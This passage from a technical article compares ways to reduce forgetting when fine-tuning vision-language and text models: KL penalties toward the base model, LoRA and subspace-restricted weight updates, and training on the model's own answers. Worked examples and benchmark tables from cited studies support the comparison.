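This is the cross-entropy loss with t in place of the label, multiplied by 1 + λ. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution equals its target, so the optimum is q = t, a weighted average of the label and the base model's prediction. Yu and colleagues showed this equivalence for their speech network. In *Speaker Adaptation for Attention-Based End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Meng, Gaur and colleagues (2019) derived it token by token for a model that generates sequences.

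In the heron example, the base model gives "herons" 0.7, "birds" 0.2 and "three" 0.1, and the label is "three". With λ = 1 the target is

- "herons": (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35
- "birds": (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.10
- "three": (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55

Plain SFT would keep pushing the probability of "three" towards 1. With the KL penalty, the probability stops rising at 0.55, where the gradient on the scores, (1 + λ)(q − t), is zero. "Herons" remains 3.5 times as likely as "birds", as it was in the base model, so training preserves the base model's ranking of the alternatives.

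The model can reach these optima only if it can set its distribution freely in every context. A real model shares its weights across contexts, and its training usually stops early, so it will only approach them.

### How reverse KL behaves differently

Reverse KL gives no such simple formula. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that all the tokens other than the label shrink by the same factor, so "herons" and "birds" again keep their ratio. The label's probability q then satisfies

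ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1/(λq)

where p is the base model's probability for the label. With p = 0.1 and λ = 1, solving this numerically gives q ≈ 0.476. The full distribution is about (0.41, 0.12, 0.48), close to the forward-KL result of (0.35, 0.10, 0.55).

The two directions differ much more at other settings. The table gives the label's probability at the optimum.

| Base probability of the label | λ | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
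|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.9996 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Under forward KL, the label's probability always reaches at least 1/(1 + λ), even if the base model gave it almost none. But forward KL grows without limit as the tuned model's probability for a token the base model favoured approaches zero, so the tuned model always keeps some probability on the base model's answers.

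Reverse KL stays finite even if the tuned model puts all its probability on the label. It then equals −ln p, where p is the probability the base model gave that label, or 2.3 nats if p is 0.1. With λ = 0.1, that adds only 0.23 to the loss, too little to stop "three" from almost entirely displacing "herons". If p is one in a million, the divergence can reach 13.8 nats, and the penalty becomes a substantial obstacle. Reverse KL can therefore let answers that were likely under the base model disappear, as long as the new answer was not too unlikely under it.

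Forward KL seems the more natural choice for retention, since forgetting means losing answers the base model would have given, though the formulas alone don't prove it is better. Neither penalty can replace the other. *Adversarial Speaker Adaptation* (2019) notes that in some cases reverse KL rises while forward KL falls.

### The cost where the base model is wrong

The penalty discourages changes to the base model's mistakes as much as to its abilities. Suppose a VLM assigns a pathology slide a probability of 0.98 for "benign" and 0.01 for "malignant", but the correct label is "malignant". With forward KL and λ = 1, the tuned model at best assigns 0.505 to "malignant" and 0.49 to "benign". With reverse KL, it assigns 0.28 to "malignant" and 0.72 to "benign", so it still classifies the slide as benign.

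How much this matters depends on how the system picks its tokens. If it always takes the most likely one, forward KL with λ up to 1 does no harm at the optimum, because the label still has the highest probability. If it samples, the probability left on other tokens produces errors, and a long answer is more likely to contain one. With λ = 0.1, a correct token that had almost no probability under the base model reaches a probability of 0.91. An answer containing ten such tokens would be correct only 39% of the time.

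Meng and colleagues saw this drawback in practice when they adapted all the weights of a speech recogniser to individual speakers, using 200 recorded utterances from each. They weighted the label by 1 − ρ and the base model's prediction by ρ, which makes λ = ρ/(1 − ρ).

| λ | Word error rate for the new speaker |
|---|---|
| Base model | 14.32% |
| 0 | 13.30% |
| 0.25 | 13.14% |
| 1 | 13.92% |
| 4 | 14.23% |

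A light penalty helped slightly, probably by reducing overfitting. At λ = 1, more than half of the improvement was gone, and at λ = 4, nearly all of it was gone.

One possible fix is to relax the penalty where the base model has low confidence. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the KL term at each token by the base model's confidence, and this worked better than the standard penalty when the researchers used RL to teach text-only models addition. The weighting would not help with the pathology slide, where the base model is wrong with high confidence, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not address overconfidence.

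A penalty towards the frozen base model also cannot preserve a task that the base model never learned, as Colasurdo and colleagues point out. If a developer trains a VLM to read pathology slides and then X-rays, the penalty does nothing to preserve the slide reading and may even weaken it. Li and Hoiem dealt with this by recording the current network's outputs again before each new task.

### Choosing λ

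Published values of λ are hard to compare because the same value can have quite different effects depending on the direction of the KL term and on whether the code sums or averages it over the answer. Li and Hoiem mostly used 1, with flattened probabilities and a separate output layer. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 with reverse KL. *Fast and accurate factorized neural transducer for text adaption* (2022) also used 0.1, in speech recognition, where the penalty recovered accuracy on general speech that plain adaptation had badly damaged, and lowered accuracy on the new domain only slightly.

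Chen and colleagues tested several penalty weights on a text-only 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the new task was 55.6% with no penalty, 60.8% at λ = 0.01, 79.9% at 0.1 and 76.6% at 0.5. They argue that the penalty improves accuracy, even though it restrains learning, because plain SFT damages general skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, that the new task also requires.

That is plausible, but the 24-point gain comes from a single random seed, and the plain run may have gone badly by chance. With a 32-billion-parameter model and three seeds, the average gain was about 2.5 points. With QwQ-32B, a model already trained heavily for reasoning, the penalty made little difference. Accuracy fell from 80.8% to 74.3% under plain SFT and to 74.5% with the penalty. Chen and colleagues mixed general data into the training set and did not measure prior abilities separately, so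 the sweep doesn't show which λ best prevents forgetting.

Another problem with a fixed weight, which Ziegler and colleagues ran into, is that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes end at quite different distances from the base model. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and had the code adjust β by at most 2% after each step, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. One target was 8 nats for a 24-token continuation, or a third of a nat per token. The same could be done in SFT, and it would make runs easier to compare. The developer would still have to find out how much divergence is acceptable, which is possible only by measuring old and new abilities at several settings.

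### Given answers and the model's own answers

In RL, the model generates an answer, and the penalty compares the tuned and base models' predictions at each token of that answer. In SFT, it usually compares them on the training answer instead. If that answer is "three", the penalty covers only the first token and perhaps the end-of-answer token. It can keep "herons" likely as a first word, but it doesn't cover what the tuned model would generate after "herons", so the model could start a caption as before and continue it badly without affecting the loss.

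Longer training answers give the penalty more token positions at which to compare the two models. Sampling from the tuned model instead applies the penalty to answers that model would generate, including new behaviors that never appear in the training data. This is slower, because the model has to generate each answer token by token. The gradient is also harder to compute, because changing the weights changes which answers are sampled. Sampling from the base model is simpler and matches the forward direction of the KL divergence. Because the base model never changes, a developer can generate all the answers once before training.

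Another way to handle short answers is to compare the models on the input. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) does this while turning a VLM into a robot controller. A frozen copy of the VLM processes the same images and text, and the loss penalises squared differences between the two models' hidden states at every decoder layer. This covers every image and text token in the input, however short the answer. But it also restricts how the model computes its outputs, so it loses some of the freedom that made constraining only the outputs attractive.

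### What this view predicts

If this view is right, how much a model forgets should depend on how far its outputs have moved from the base model's on inputs that test its prior abilities, regardless of how much its weights have changed. Two models with the same divergence on those inputs should forget roughly the same amount, even if one model's weights changed ten times as much. Showing that forgetting and divergence rise together would not be enough to confirm the view, because longer or harsher training could cause both.

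The penalty should also reduce forgetting for a given amount of learning, not just by slowing training down. At equal gains, a fully fine-tuned model with the penalty should forget no more than one trained with LoRA. The penalty should hinder learning most on examples where the base model was confidently wrong.

The penalty should also protect less on inputs that differ more from the anchor inputs, as Li and Hoiem found with photographs and digits. If a penalty computed on photographs failed to protect chart reading, that would be evidence against the choice of anchor inputs more than against constraining outputs. The value of constraining outputs would be in doubt if a penalty on broad, well-chosen inputs preserved earlier abilities no better than a lower learning rate did at the same new-task score.

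## Second view: limit how the weights can change

A limit on how the weights can change applies to every input, whereas a KL penalty acts only on its anchor inputs. If training can change only a small part of what each layer does, the model should keep most of its earlier behaviour, including abilities the developer didn't test. The developer also doesn't need reference data, a second copy of the model or a record of the base model's answers.

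The methods in this section restrict the directions in which the weights can change, rather than the total distance they move. LoRA limits how many directions training can use in each weight matrix, and a newer method, Subspace Tuning, also fixes which ones. Li and Hoiem's objection that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs applies to limits on total distance.

### What LoRA restricts

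A weight matrix W turns an input vector x of length D_in into an output vector of length D_out. LoRA freezes W and replaces it with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

where A has r rows and D_in columns, and B has D_out rows and r columns. The developer chooses the rank r and the scaling constant α, and training changes only A and B. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the first outputs are exactly those of the base model. Afterwards the developer can add the correction into W, and the model then runs as fast as before.

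The decoder of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL uses vectors of 3,584 numbers. A 3,584 × 3,584 matrix has 12,845,056 weights, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. At rank 16, A and B have 57,344 entries each, for a total of r(D_in + D_out) = 114,688 trainable numbers, about 0.9% as many as in the full matrix.

For an input x, the correction adds (α/r)B(Ax) to the output. At rank 16, LoRA computes 16 numbers from the input and uses them to shift the output along 16 directions. The correction can't shift the output along the other 3,568 directions, whatever the input. If all 16 numbers are zero, it leaves the output unchanged, but few hidden vectors will give exactly zero.

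But the formula doesn't limit the size of the correction. The single training step described earlier, which made "three" more likely in a caption as well as in a count, changed the decoder's last matrix by −η(p − e)hᵀ. This change has rank one, so even LoRA with r = 1 could reproduce it. Suppose a rank-one correction raises the score of "three" by 4 on the heron photograph. The probability of "three" then rises from 10% to 86%, and the forward KL from the base model is 1.45 nats. Doubling the correction leaves its rank at one but raises the KL to 4.90 nats.

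In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the size of a correction. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-VL-4B to locate objects, scaled the finished correction by different factors before adding it to the weights, and trained each version to control a simulated robot. The robot succeeded in 92.4% of trials with no correction, 95.6% at the normal size and 92.7% at double size. Doubling the correction changed neither its rank nor its directions, so the increase in size alone removed nearly all the benefit. These success rates measure how useful the model was for later training, and only indirectly how much it had forgotten.

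### Learning less and forgetting less

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, and it covers text-only models. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result: LoRA kept more of the base model's knowledge than full fine-tuning but improved less on the new task.

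The two halves of that finding may have the same cause. A model that has learned less has usually changed less, so stopping full fine-tuning early might have given a similar result. The advantage also depends on the LoRA settings. According to Sliwa and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found that some settings add strong new directions to the weight matrices, unlike any in the original weights, and that these directions cause extra forgetting.

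### Evidence from robot controllers

Much of the evidence on VLMs comes from robotics, where researchers train a VLM further to output movement commands, turning it into a vision-language-action model (VLA). These commands are very different from the text a VLM normally produces, so this training puts the model's existing abilities at unusual risk.

In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) wrote robot movements as ordinary text and trained Gemma-3-12B on them with LoRA. They compared the resulting model with OpenVLA, a robot controller made by fully fine-tuning a different VLM, Prismatic. OpenVLA represents movements with tokens that its base model almost never used.

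| Model | MMMU | MMStar | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic 7B (base) | 35.0 | 38.8 | 42.5 |
| OpenVLA | 26.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B (base) | 46.0 | 46.3 | 68.9 |
| Gemma, LoRA, movements as text | 42.7 | 48.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemma, LoRA, movements as rare tokens | 45.9 | 45.2 | 64.2 |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA, because the base models, their sizes and the robot data all differ. OpenVLA also probably scored zero because it no longer answers in usable text, so it may still have some of its knowledge.

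The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since they differ only in how the movements are written. Prior abilities survived about equally well in both, so the text format was probably not what protected them. The format did affect performance on the robot. When told to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, the model trained on text succeeded in 60% of trials and the other model in 30%. A model can therefore keep its prior abilities on benchmarks and still fail to use them in the new task.

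*How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this. A robot arm has to put a cube on one of three cards printed with emojis, and the instruction specifies which emoji. Robot datasets contain almost no emojis, so the ability to recognise them must come from the VLM. The baseline started from the VLM PaliGemma, was fully trained on 913,000 robot recordings, and was then fully fine-tuned on 500 recordings of the emoji task. When tested on emojis that weren't in those 500 recordings, it put the cube on a card in 93.6% of trials, but chose the right card in only 45.2% of these. Guessing would be right one time in three, so after correcting for chance, the baseline recognised about 18% of the emojis. In a separate test, PaliGemma identified 89% of them.

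Switching to LoRA for the last stage alone helped only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues used it in both stages, along with a fully trained module that produces the movements, the model recognised over 90%. Most of the damage must have happened in the long first stage, and restricting the weights afterwards could not undo it. But the LoRA model needed about 20,000 steps to learn a simple pick-and-place movement, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the baseline, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the approach would scale to complex skills.

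Lin and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 800,000 questions about locating objects or about scenes viewed from a robot's or person's own position, once with LoRA at rank 16 and once with full fine-tuning, at the same learning rate. The LoRA run also trained the last quarter of the vision encoder directly, so it was not purely low-rank. GPT-5.4 graded the new-task answers from 0 to 10. The last column gives average success on two robot benchmarks after identical further training.

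| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | New task | MMBench | MMStar | Robot success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 84.2 | 62.4 | 71.4% |
| Locating objects, LoRA | 5.6 | 84.6 | 62.4 | 73.2% |
| Locating objects, full | 6.8 | 68.2 | 42.1 | 68.8% |
| Own viewpoint, LoRA | 5.1 | 81.7 | 62.7 | 72.6% |
| Own viewpoint, full | 7.2 | 68.5 | 40.3 | 67.8% |

Full fine-tuning lowered the model's average score across the two general benchmarks by about 18 points, while LoRA lowered it by at most about one. Two other base models, Qwen3-VL-2B and PaliGemma2-3B, also did worse on robot tasks after full fine-tuning than with no extra training. LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on both, though its gains on PaliGemma2 were small or negative.

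This is good evidence that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both use the same training settings. It is weaker evidence that LoRA forgets less for the same amount of learning, because full fine-tuning learned both new tasks clearly better. Both methods also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2.5 times the rate at which *Model-Dowser* found severe damage to LLaVA, so full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have forgotten much less.

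LoRA can also run short of capacity. Lin and colleagues trained on robot recordings and measured success on a simulated humanoid. With the recordings alone, LoRA at rank 64 reached 54.0% and full fine-tuning reached 52.0%. When they added questions about images to the training data, full fine-tuning rose to 53.2%, while LoRA fell to 52.4% at rank 64 and scored 51.5% at rank 16. The gaps are small, but they fit the idea that a single low-rank correction has difficulty fitting two quite different kinds of training data.

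### Choosing which directions to protect

LoRA leaves the choice of directions to training. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, proposed a method that fixes them in advance, called Subspace Tuning (SST), and tested it on text-only models. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term takes the input's component along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The leading terms, those with the largest σᵢ, have the largest effect on the output for an input component of a given size.

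SST protects these leading directions. Chavan and colleagues cite earlier findings that changing these directions can damage a model disproportionately, and that reinforcement learning, which often causes less forgetting than SFT, mostly changes weights outside them. These findings make the choice reasonable, but they don't show that any particular ability is stored in those directions.

If Uₖ and Vₖ contain the first k output and input directions, SST replaces each proposed update ΔW with

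(I − UₖUₖᵀ) ΔW (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

The left factor removes any part of an update that would write to a protected output direction, and the right factor removes any part that would respond to a protected input direction. By default, SST protects 99% of the directions. In a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, that leaves 36 on each side, so an update has only 36 × 36 = 1,296 free parameters, far fewer than LoRA has at rank 16. Updates to rectangular matrices are less restricted. An optional refresh recomputes the decomposition from the current weights every 10 or 100 steps, which frees new directions for learning but weakens the protection somewhat.

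The projection has to come after the optimiser has computed its step. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size, which changes the direction of the step. Suppose a model has two weights and training may move them only along (3, 1). A projected gradient of (3, 1) meets this constraint, but Adam's first step rescales both coordinates to about the same size and moves the weights along (1, 1). A fifth of that step's squared length lies in the protected direction, perpendicular to (3, 1).

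Chavan and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 60 steps to complete eight simple sentences, such as "The capital of France is". They then measured how much the model's loss had risen on four unrelated sentences.

| What the method projects | Rise in loss on other sentences (nats per token) | Share of weight change in protected directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 98% |
| The gradient | 0.72 | 69% |
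| The gradient, then the total weight change | 3.28 | 0% |
| The optimiser's step (SST) | 0.13 | 0% |

The method in the third row complicates the theory because it stayed entirely out of the protected directions, yet did 25 times as much damage as SST. Adam received only the small projected gradient, so it divided by a small number and took steps that were too large. Even in this tiny experiment, limiting the damage depended heavily on the size of the steps as well as their direction.

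The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B separately on worked reasoning in science, finance, pathology and medicine. The table averages the four runs, and "prior abilities" is the mean of five general benchmarks. OPLoRA is a LoRA variant that also keeps its correction out of the leading directions, though its published settings protect only the first 16 to 128 of these.

| Training of Qwen3-8B (text-only) | New task | Prior abilities |
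|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| SFT | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| OPLoRA, published settings | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| OPLoRA, 99% protected | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| SST, no refresh | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| SST, refresh every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

SST without refresh matched SFT on the new tasks and kept 42 more points of prior ability. Raising OPLoRA's protection to 99% recovered 10 points, so the amount protected matters, but OPLoRA still did worse than SST.

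The average doesn't show how little some of these models learned. Without refresh, SST gained 20 points in science and 2.5 in finance, and ended slightly below the base model in pathology and medicine. Refreshing every 10 steps produced gains in all four subjects, but prior ability fell about 6 points below the base model's. SST with refresh is probably the fairer version to compare with SFT, and it still balanced learning and forgetting far better than SFT did.

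This comparison may also understate how well SFT can perform. Chavan and colleagues used one learning rate for both methods, again 5 × 10⁻⁵, and acknowledge that the trade-off between learning and forgetting still needs to be measured with proper tuning. When they varied the rate on the finance task, plain SFT scored highest of any method on the new task at the lowest rate. Some of SFT's forgetting is also a formatting failure. After training on medicine, its score on a code-writing test fell from 91.5 to 0.0, and they note that the tuned models often stopped producing code that compiles.

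The benefit of SST was less consistent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning. SST halved the loss of prior abilities after training on tool use, from 11.3 points to 5.6. After training on science, it did not reduce the loss (5.7 points, against 5.5 for SFT), even with the protected share lowered to 90%.

SST also kept the model's outputs closer to the base model's than ordinary training did, with a KL divergence two to four times smaller on general text. Its success is therefore compatible with the first view, since limiting changes to the weights may help by limiting changes to the outputs. In the same paper, a KL penalty on the training answers did much worse, but that result needs to be considered alongside other tests of the penalty.

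### When LoRA itself forgets

LoRA has also caused severe forgetting in some cases, as in the LLaVA model that called an airplane an 8. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA*, Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM with standard LoRA on Harvard-FairVLMed, an eye-imaging dataset, and then on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. The model lost over 50% of its original accuracy.

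This result is consistent with the robot studies, because the lost ability came from fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the base model's weights and stores what the model learns from the first dataset in the correction BA. If training continues on the same correction, the second dataset can overwrite it. A KL penalty towards the original base model doesn't protect earlier fine-tuning either. In *SEFE*'s eight-task sequence with varied answer styles, the model lost more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning (20.3 points per task against 15.4). The training settings may have differed, but these figures provide no evidence that LoRA protects earlier fine-tuning.

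Using several small LoRA modules can help reduce forgetting. Nejati Manzari and colleagues report a loss of over 20% for a version with a router that picks a few modules for each input, but only about 5% for their own method, which also starts each module from a different part of the singular value spectrum. New data can then change some modules and leave others mostly alone.

Base abilities can suffer under LoRA too, and a low rank doesn't prevent it. Sliwa and colleagues trained text-only Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics, at rank 16 in their main experiments, and measured prior abilities on three commonsense tests. Their method, LaLoRA, adds a penalty of the form

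(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is a LoRA weight, θᵢ⁰ its starting value, and Fᵢ an estimate of how much changing it would harm the commonsense answers. They also tried a simpler penalty that treats all the weights alike. Each penalty appears below at a strong and a weaker setting.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B, rank 16 (text-only) | Mathematics | Prior abilities |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 24.8% | 60.9% |
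| LaLoRA, strong | 24.0% | 64.9% |
| LaLoRA, weaker | 25.3% | 63.5% |
| Equal penalty, strong | 18.4% | 65.7% |
| Equal penalty, weaker | 24.8% | 63.3% |

Ordinary LoRA scored four points lower on prior abilities than the strong version of LaLoRA, while their mathematics scores were almost the same. Sliwa and colleagues report that LaLoRA's improvement holds across a wide range of ranks, so tuning the rank r is no substitute for controlling what the correction does.

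LaLoRA needs some reference data to compute Fᵢ, which removes part of this view's original appeal, although one or two small batches per dataset were enough. The data helped mainly at the strong setting, where the equal penalty lowered the mathematics score by over six points. At the weaker setting, the equal penalty, which uses no reference data, did almost as well as LaLoRA by keeping the correction small.

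## Third view: train on answers the model itself is likely to give

The third view is that forgetting comes from the training answers themselves, which limits on outputs and limits on weights both leave unchanged. In ordinary SFT, people or other models write these answers, often in words the base model would hardly ever use. To reproduce them, the model has to change its output probabilities a lot, and much of that change has nothing to do with the task. A model that learns from its own successful answers was already fairly likely to give them, so it should need to change very little, even without a KL penalty. On-policy data is the term for answers sampled from the model being trained.

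### The nearest correct solution

If the training answers are sampled from the model's own distribution, they average out to its prediction, so the average SFT gradient (the prediction minus the training answer) is zero. The model therefore learns nothing, on average, from its own answers unless they are filtered to keep only the good ones.

Suppose the question about the heron photograph accepts both "herons" and "birds", to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. If the model samples answers and discards the wrong ones, 78% of the remaining answers are "herons" and 22% are "birds". A model that learned exactly this distribution would always be right, and its reverse KL from the base model would be only 0.11 nats. A model that learned from an annotator who always writes "birds" would also always be right, but its reverse KL from the base model would be 1.61 nats.

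The filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed, is the closest to the base model of all models that always answer correctly. Its KL divergence from the base model is −ln s, where s is the base model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.11 nats when s is 0.9 but 6.9 nats when s is 0.001, so even the closest solution is far away if the base model rarely succeeds.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods, the family of RL algorithms that includes GRPO, lead to this nearest solution when the reward is either 1 or 0. Their proof divides training into rounds of two steps. First, the model samples answers and keeps the correct ones, which gives the always-correct distribution closest to the current model. Then the model moves as close to that distribution as its weights allow. Repeating these steps leads to the solution with the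 smallest reverse KL from the starting model, among those the model can represent.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The set of possible answers is finite.
- The distributions the model can produce form an exponential family, a class with a convenient geometry, and each gives every answer some probability.
- At least one of those distributions is always correct.
- The model fits the filtered answers exactly in each round, or with errors that add up to a finite total.

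Neural networks do not generally have this geometry, as the paper acknowledges. The second and third assumptions also conflict, because a model that gives every answer some probability is sometimes wrong, so the result can hold only as a limit. The fourth assumption is also hard to meet. If training could set each score freely, a small policy gradient step in the heron example would raise the score of "herons" by 0.07 times the learning rate and the score of "birds" by 0.02 times the learning rate. The ratio between their probabilities would grow, while the nearest solution keeps it at 3.5. The theorem is better read as a reason to expect GRPO to tend toward the nearest solution than as a description of what GRPO does. It also concerns only the new task, so it doesn't by itself imply that other abilities survive.

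### Jigsaw puzzles

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested this view on VLMs with a task the base models could not do at all. They cut photographs into nine tiles, shuffled the tiles and asked Qwen2.5-VL for the correct order. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models both scored 0% on 100 test puzzles. The researchers then trained each model in four ways:

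- GRPO, with a reward for correct tiles, complete solutions and the right format
- SFT on the bare answers
- SFT on answers with reasoning written by GPT-4o, which had seen the solution
- SFT on correct answers, with reasoning, sampled from the model that GRPO had trained

RefCOCO in the table tests whether a model can locate an object from a description.

| Model and training | Puzzles | RefCOCO | MME | POPE | MMMU |
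|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, base | 0 | 88.8 | 2140 | 86.9 | 46.9 |
| 3B, GRPO | 66 | 88.4 | 2137 | 86.5 | 46.3 |
| 3B, SFT, bare answers | 53 | 6.1 | 1631 | 85.9 | 43.4 |
| 3B, SFT, GPT-4o reasoning | 70 | 74.2 | 1478 | 69.4 | 43.0 |
| 3B, SFT, GRPO model's answers | 70 | 84.6 | 2132 | 85.4 | 44.3 |
| 7B, base | 0 | 90.0 | 2333 | 86.2 | 51.3 |
| 7B, GRPO | 75 | 89.4 | 2325 | 86.0 | 50.0 |
| 7B, SFT, bare answers | 80 | 32.9 | 479 | 16.3 | 22.4 |
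| 7B, SFT, GPT-4o reasoning | 78 | 52.5 | 2084 | 74.1 | 46.1 |
| 7B, SFT, GRPO model's answers | 81 | 81.4 | 2207 | 83.1 | 48.8 |

GRPO barely lowered scores on these benchmarks, while SFT on bare answers lowered them severely. Much of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Puzzles and RefCOCO both require numbers in brackets, and the SFT models often answered RefCOCO questions with a plain list of numbers instead of a labelled box. The 7B model scored 16.3% on POPE's yes/no questions, which is far below chance, so that score must also mostly reflect unusable answers.

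Comparing GRPO with SFT doesn't isolate the effect of the answers, because GRPO used a KL penalty and a tenth of SFT's learning rate. The two SFT runs with reasoning are a much better comparison because they used the same settings and reached similar puzzle scores. Training on answers from the GRPO model instead of GPT-4o reduced the drop in RefCOCO score from 14.6 points to 4.2 for the smaller model and from 37.5 to 8.6 for the larger one.

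A follow-up experiment suggests that the answers needn't come from successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues stopped GRPO after one epoch, when the model still solved under 5% of the puzzles. They collected its reasoning, attached the correct solutions and fine-tuned the base model on the result. The 3B model then solved 84% of the puzzles and scored 84.5 on RefCOCO, and the 7B model solved 79% and scored 86.0. Most of that reasoning must have come from failed attempts, so the model was unlikely to give the final answers it learned from and had written only the text around them.

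The third view is close to the first, because SFT on text sampled from a model has the same expected loss, up to a constant, as a forward KL penalty towards that model. Training on long stretches of familiar reasoning may therefore have kept the outputs close to the original model's, while the model learned the task from a few answer tokens.

Zhang and colleagues base their own explanation on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The GRPO model's answers had a lower perplexity under the base model than GPT-4o's did. To a first approximation, training on either of two examples changes the probability of the other by the same amount. They infer that if learning the prior abilities made these answers likely, training on the answers should do those abilities little harm. But an answer can also have low perplexity just because its wording is plain.

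The learning rate still mattered when the models trained on familiar answers. When the researchers doubled it to 2 × 10⁻⁵, the 7B model trained on the GRPO model's answers fell to 70.2 on RefCOCO after only 300 steps, not much better than the 62.0 it scored with GPT-4o's reasoning. The source of the answers still made a large difference for the 3B model, which scored 80.5 with the GRPO model's answers and 0.2 with GPT-4o's reasoning.

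### Seven tasks in a row

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven tasks, one after another. They compared SFT with the RL algorithms GRPO, RLOO and ReMax. The table gives accuracy after the last task, with the tasks in training order.

| Task | Base | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
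| ScienceQA (science questions) | 90.5 | 76.1 | 93.0 |
| TextVQA (text in images) | 62.8 | 55.8 | 74.8 |
| VizWiz (photos by visually impaired people) | 45.5 | 46.8 | 51.8 |
| GQA (objects and their relations) | 47.2 | 58.5 | 65.9 |
| Geometry3K (geometry) | 37.7 | 20.2 | 38.4 |
| PathVQA (pathology images) | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| Super-CLEVR (synthetic scenes) | 41.1 | 58.2 | 54.2 |
| Average | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 |

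ScienceQA gives the fairest comparison because both models had learned it about equally well. As training continued on later tasks, the SFT model's score fell from 95.2% to 76.1%, while the GRPO model's fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. Across all tasks, the average drop from the best score to the final one was 10.4 points for SFT and 2.3 for GRPO.

On PathVQA, one of the later tasks, GRPO gained fewer than 20 points over the base model, while SFT gained 40. GRPO still had the higher average because it kept more of its performance on earlier tasks and because SFT lowered the score on Geometry3K. Forgetting between tasks can't fully explain that drop, since SFT on all seven tasks at once also scored only 18.1% on Geometry3K.

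Scores for general abilities followed the same pattern, with one exception. The prompts asked the model to reason before answering. MMLU-Pro is a text-only test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Benchmark | Base | SFT | GRPO | RLOO | ReMax | GRPO, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 35.4 | 45.2 |
| POPE | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 85.2 | 74.2 |

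The ReMax model lost 12 points on MMLU-Pro even though it also learned from its own answers, so on-policy data doesn't guarantee retention. When prompts asked for a direct answer, it did slightly better than the base model, which suggests it may have lost the ability to reason usefully in writing more than it lost knowledge. The SFT model still lost about nine points on MMMU and ten on MMLU-Pro with these prompts.

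Lai and colleagues found the same ordering for Qwen3-VL-8B on three of the tasks, with an average drop of 7.1 points for SFT and 0.2 for GRPO. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, replaying old examples as 25% of the data reduced SFT's drop from 4.4 points to 2.8, compared with 0.4 for GRPO. But SFT in the main experiment again used ten times GRPO's learning rate. The study shows that one common RL recipe causes less forgetting than one common SFT recipe, but not how much of the gap comes from the source of the answers.

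### Which part of reinforcement learning helps

Unlike SFT, RL trains on answers the model itself generates. It also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which are absent from SFT's training data. To separate the two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the text-only model Qwen2.5-3B on chemistry questions with four objectives.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
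|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and runs SFT on the correct ones. SimPO trains the model to prefer a given correct answer to a given wrong one. 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO balanced learning and forgetting about equally well, and both did better than SFT and SimPO. They also stayed closer to the base model at the same new-task accuracy, without any KL penalty. Training on wrong answers therefore seems to matter little, at least on this task. The researchers tried several learning rates for every objective, with overlapping ranges for RL and SFT, which makes this comparison fairer than those in the VLM studies.

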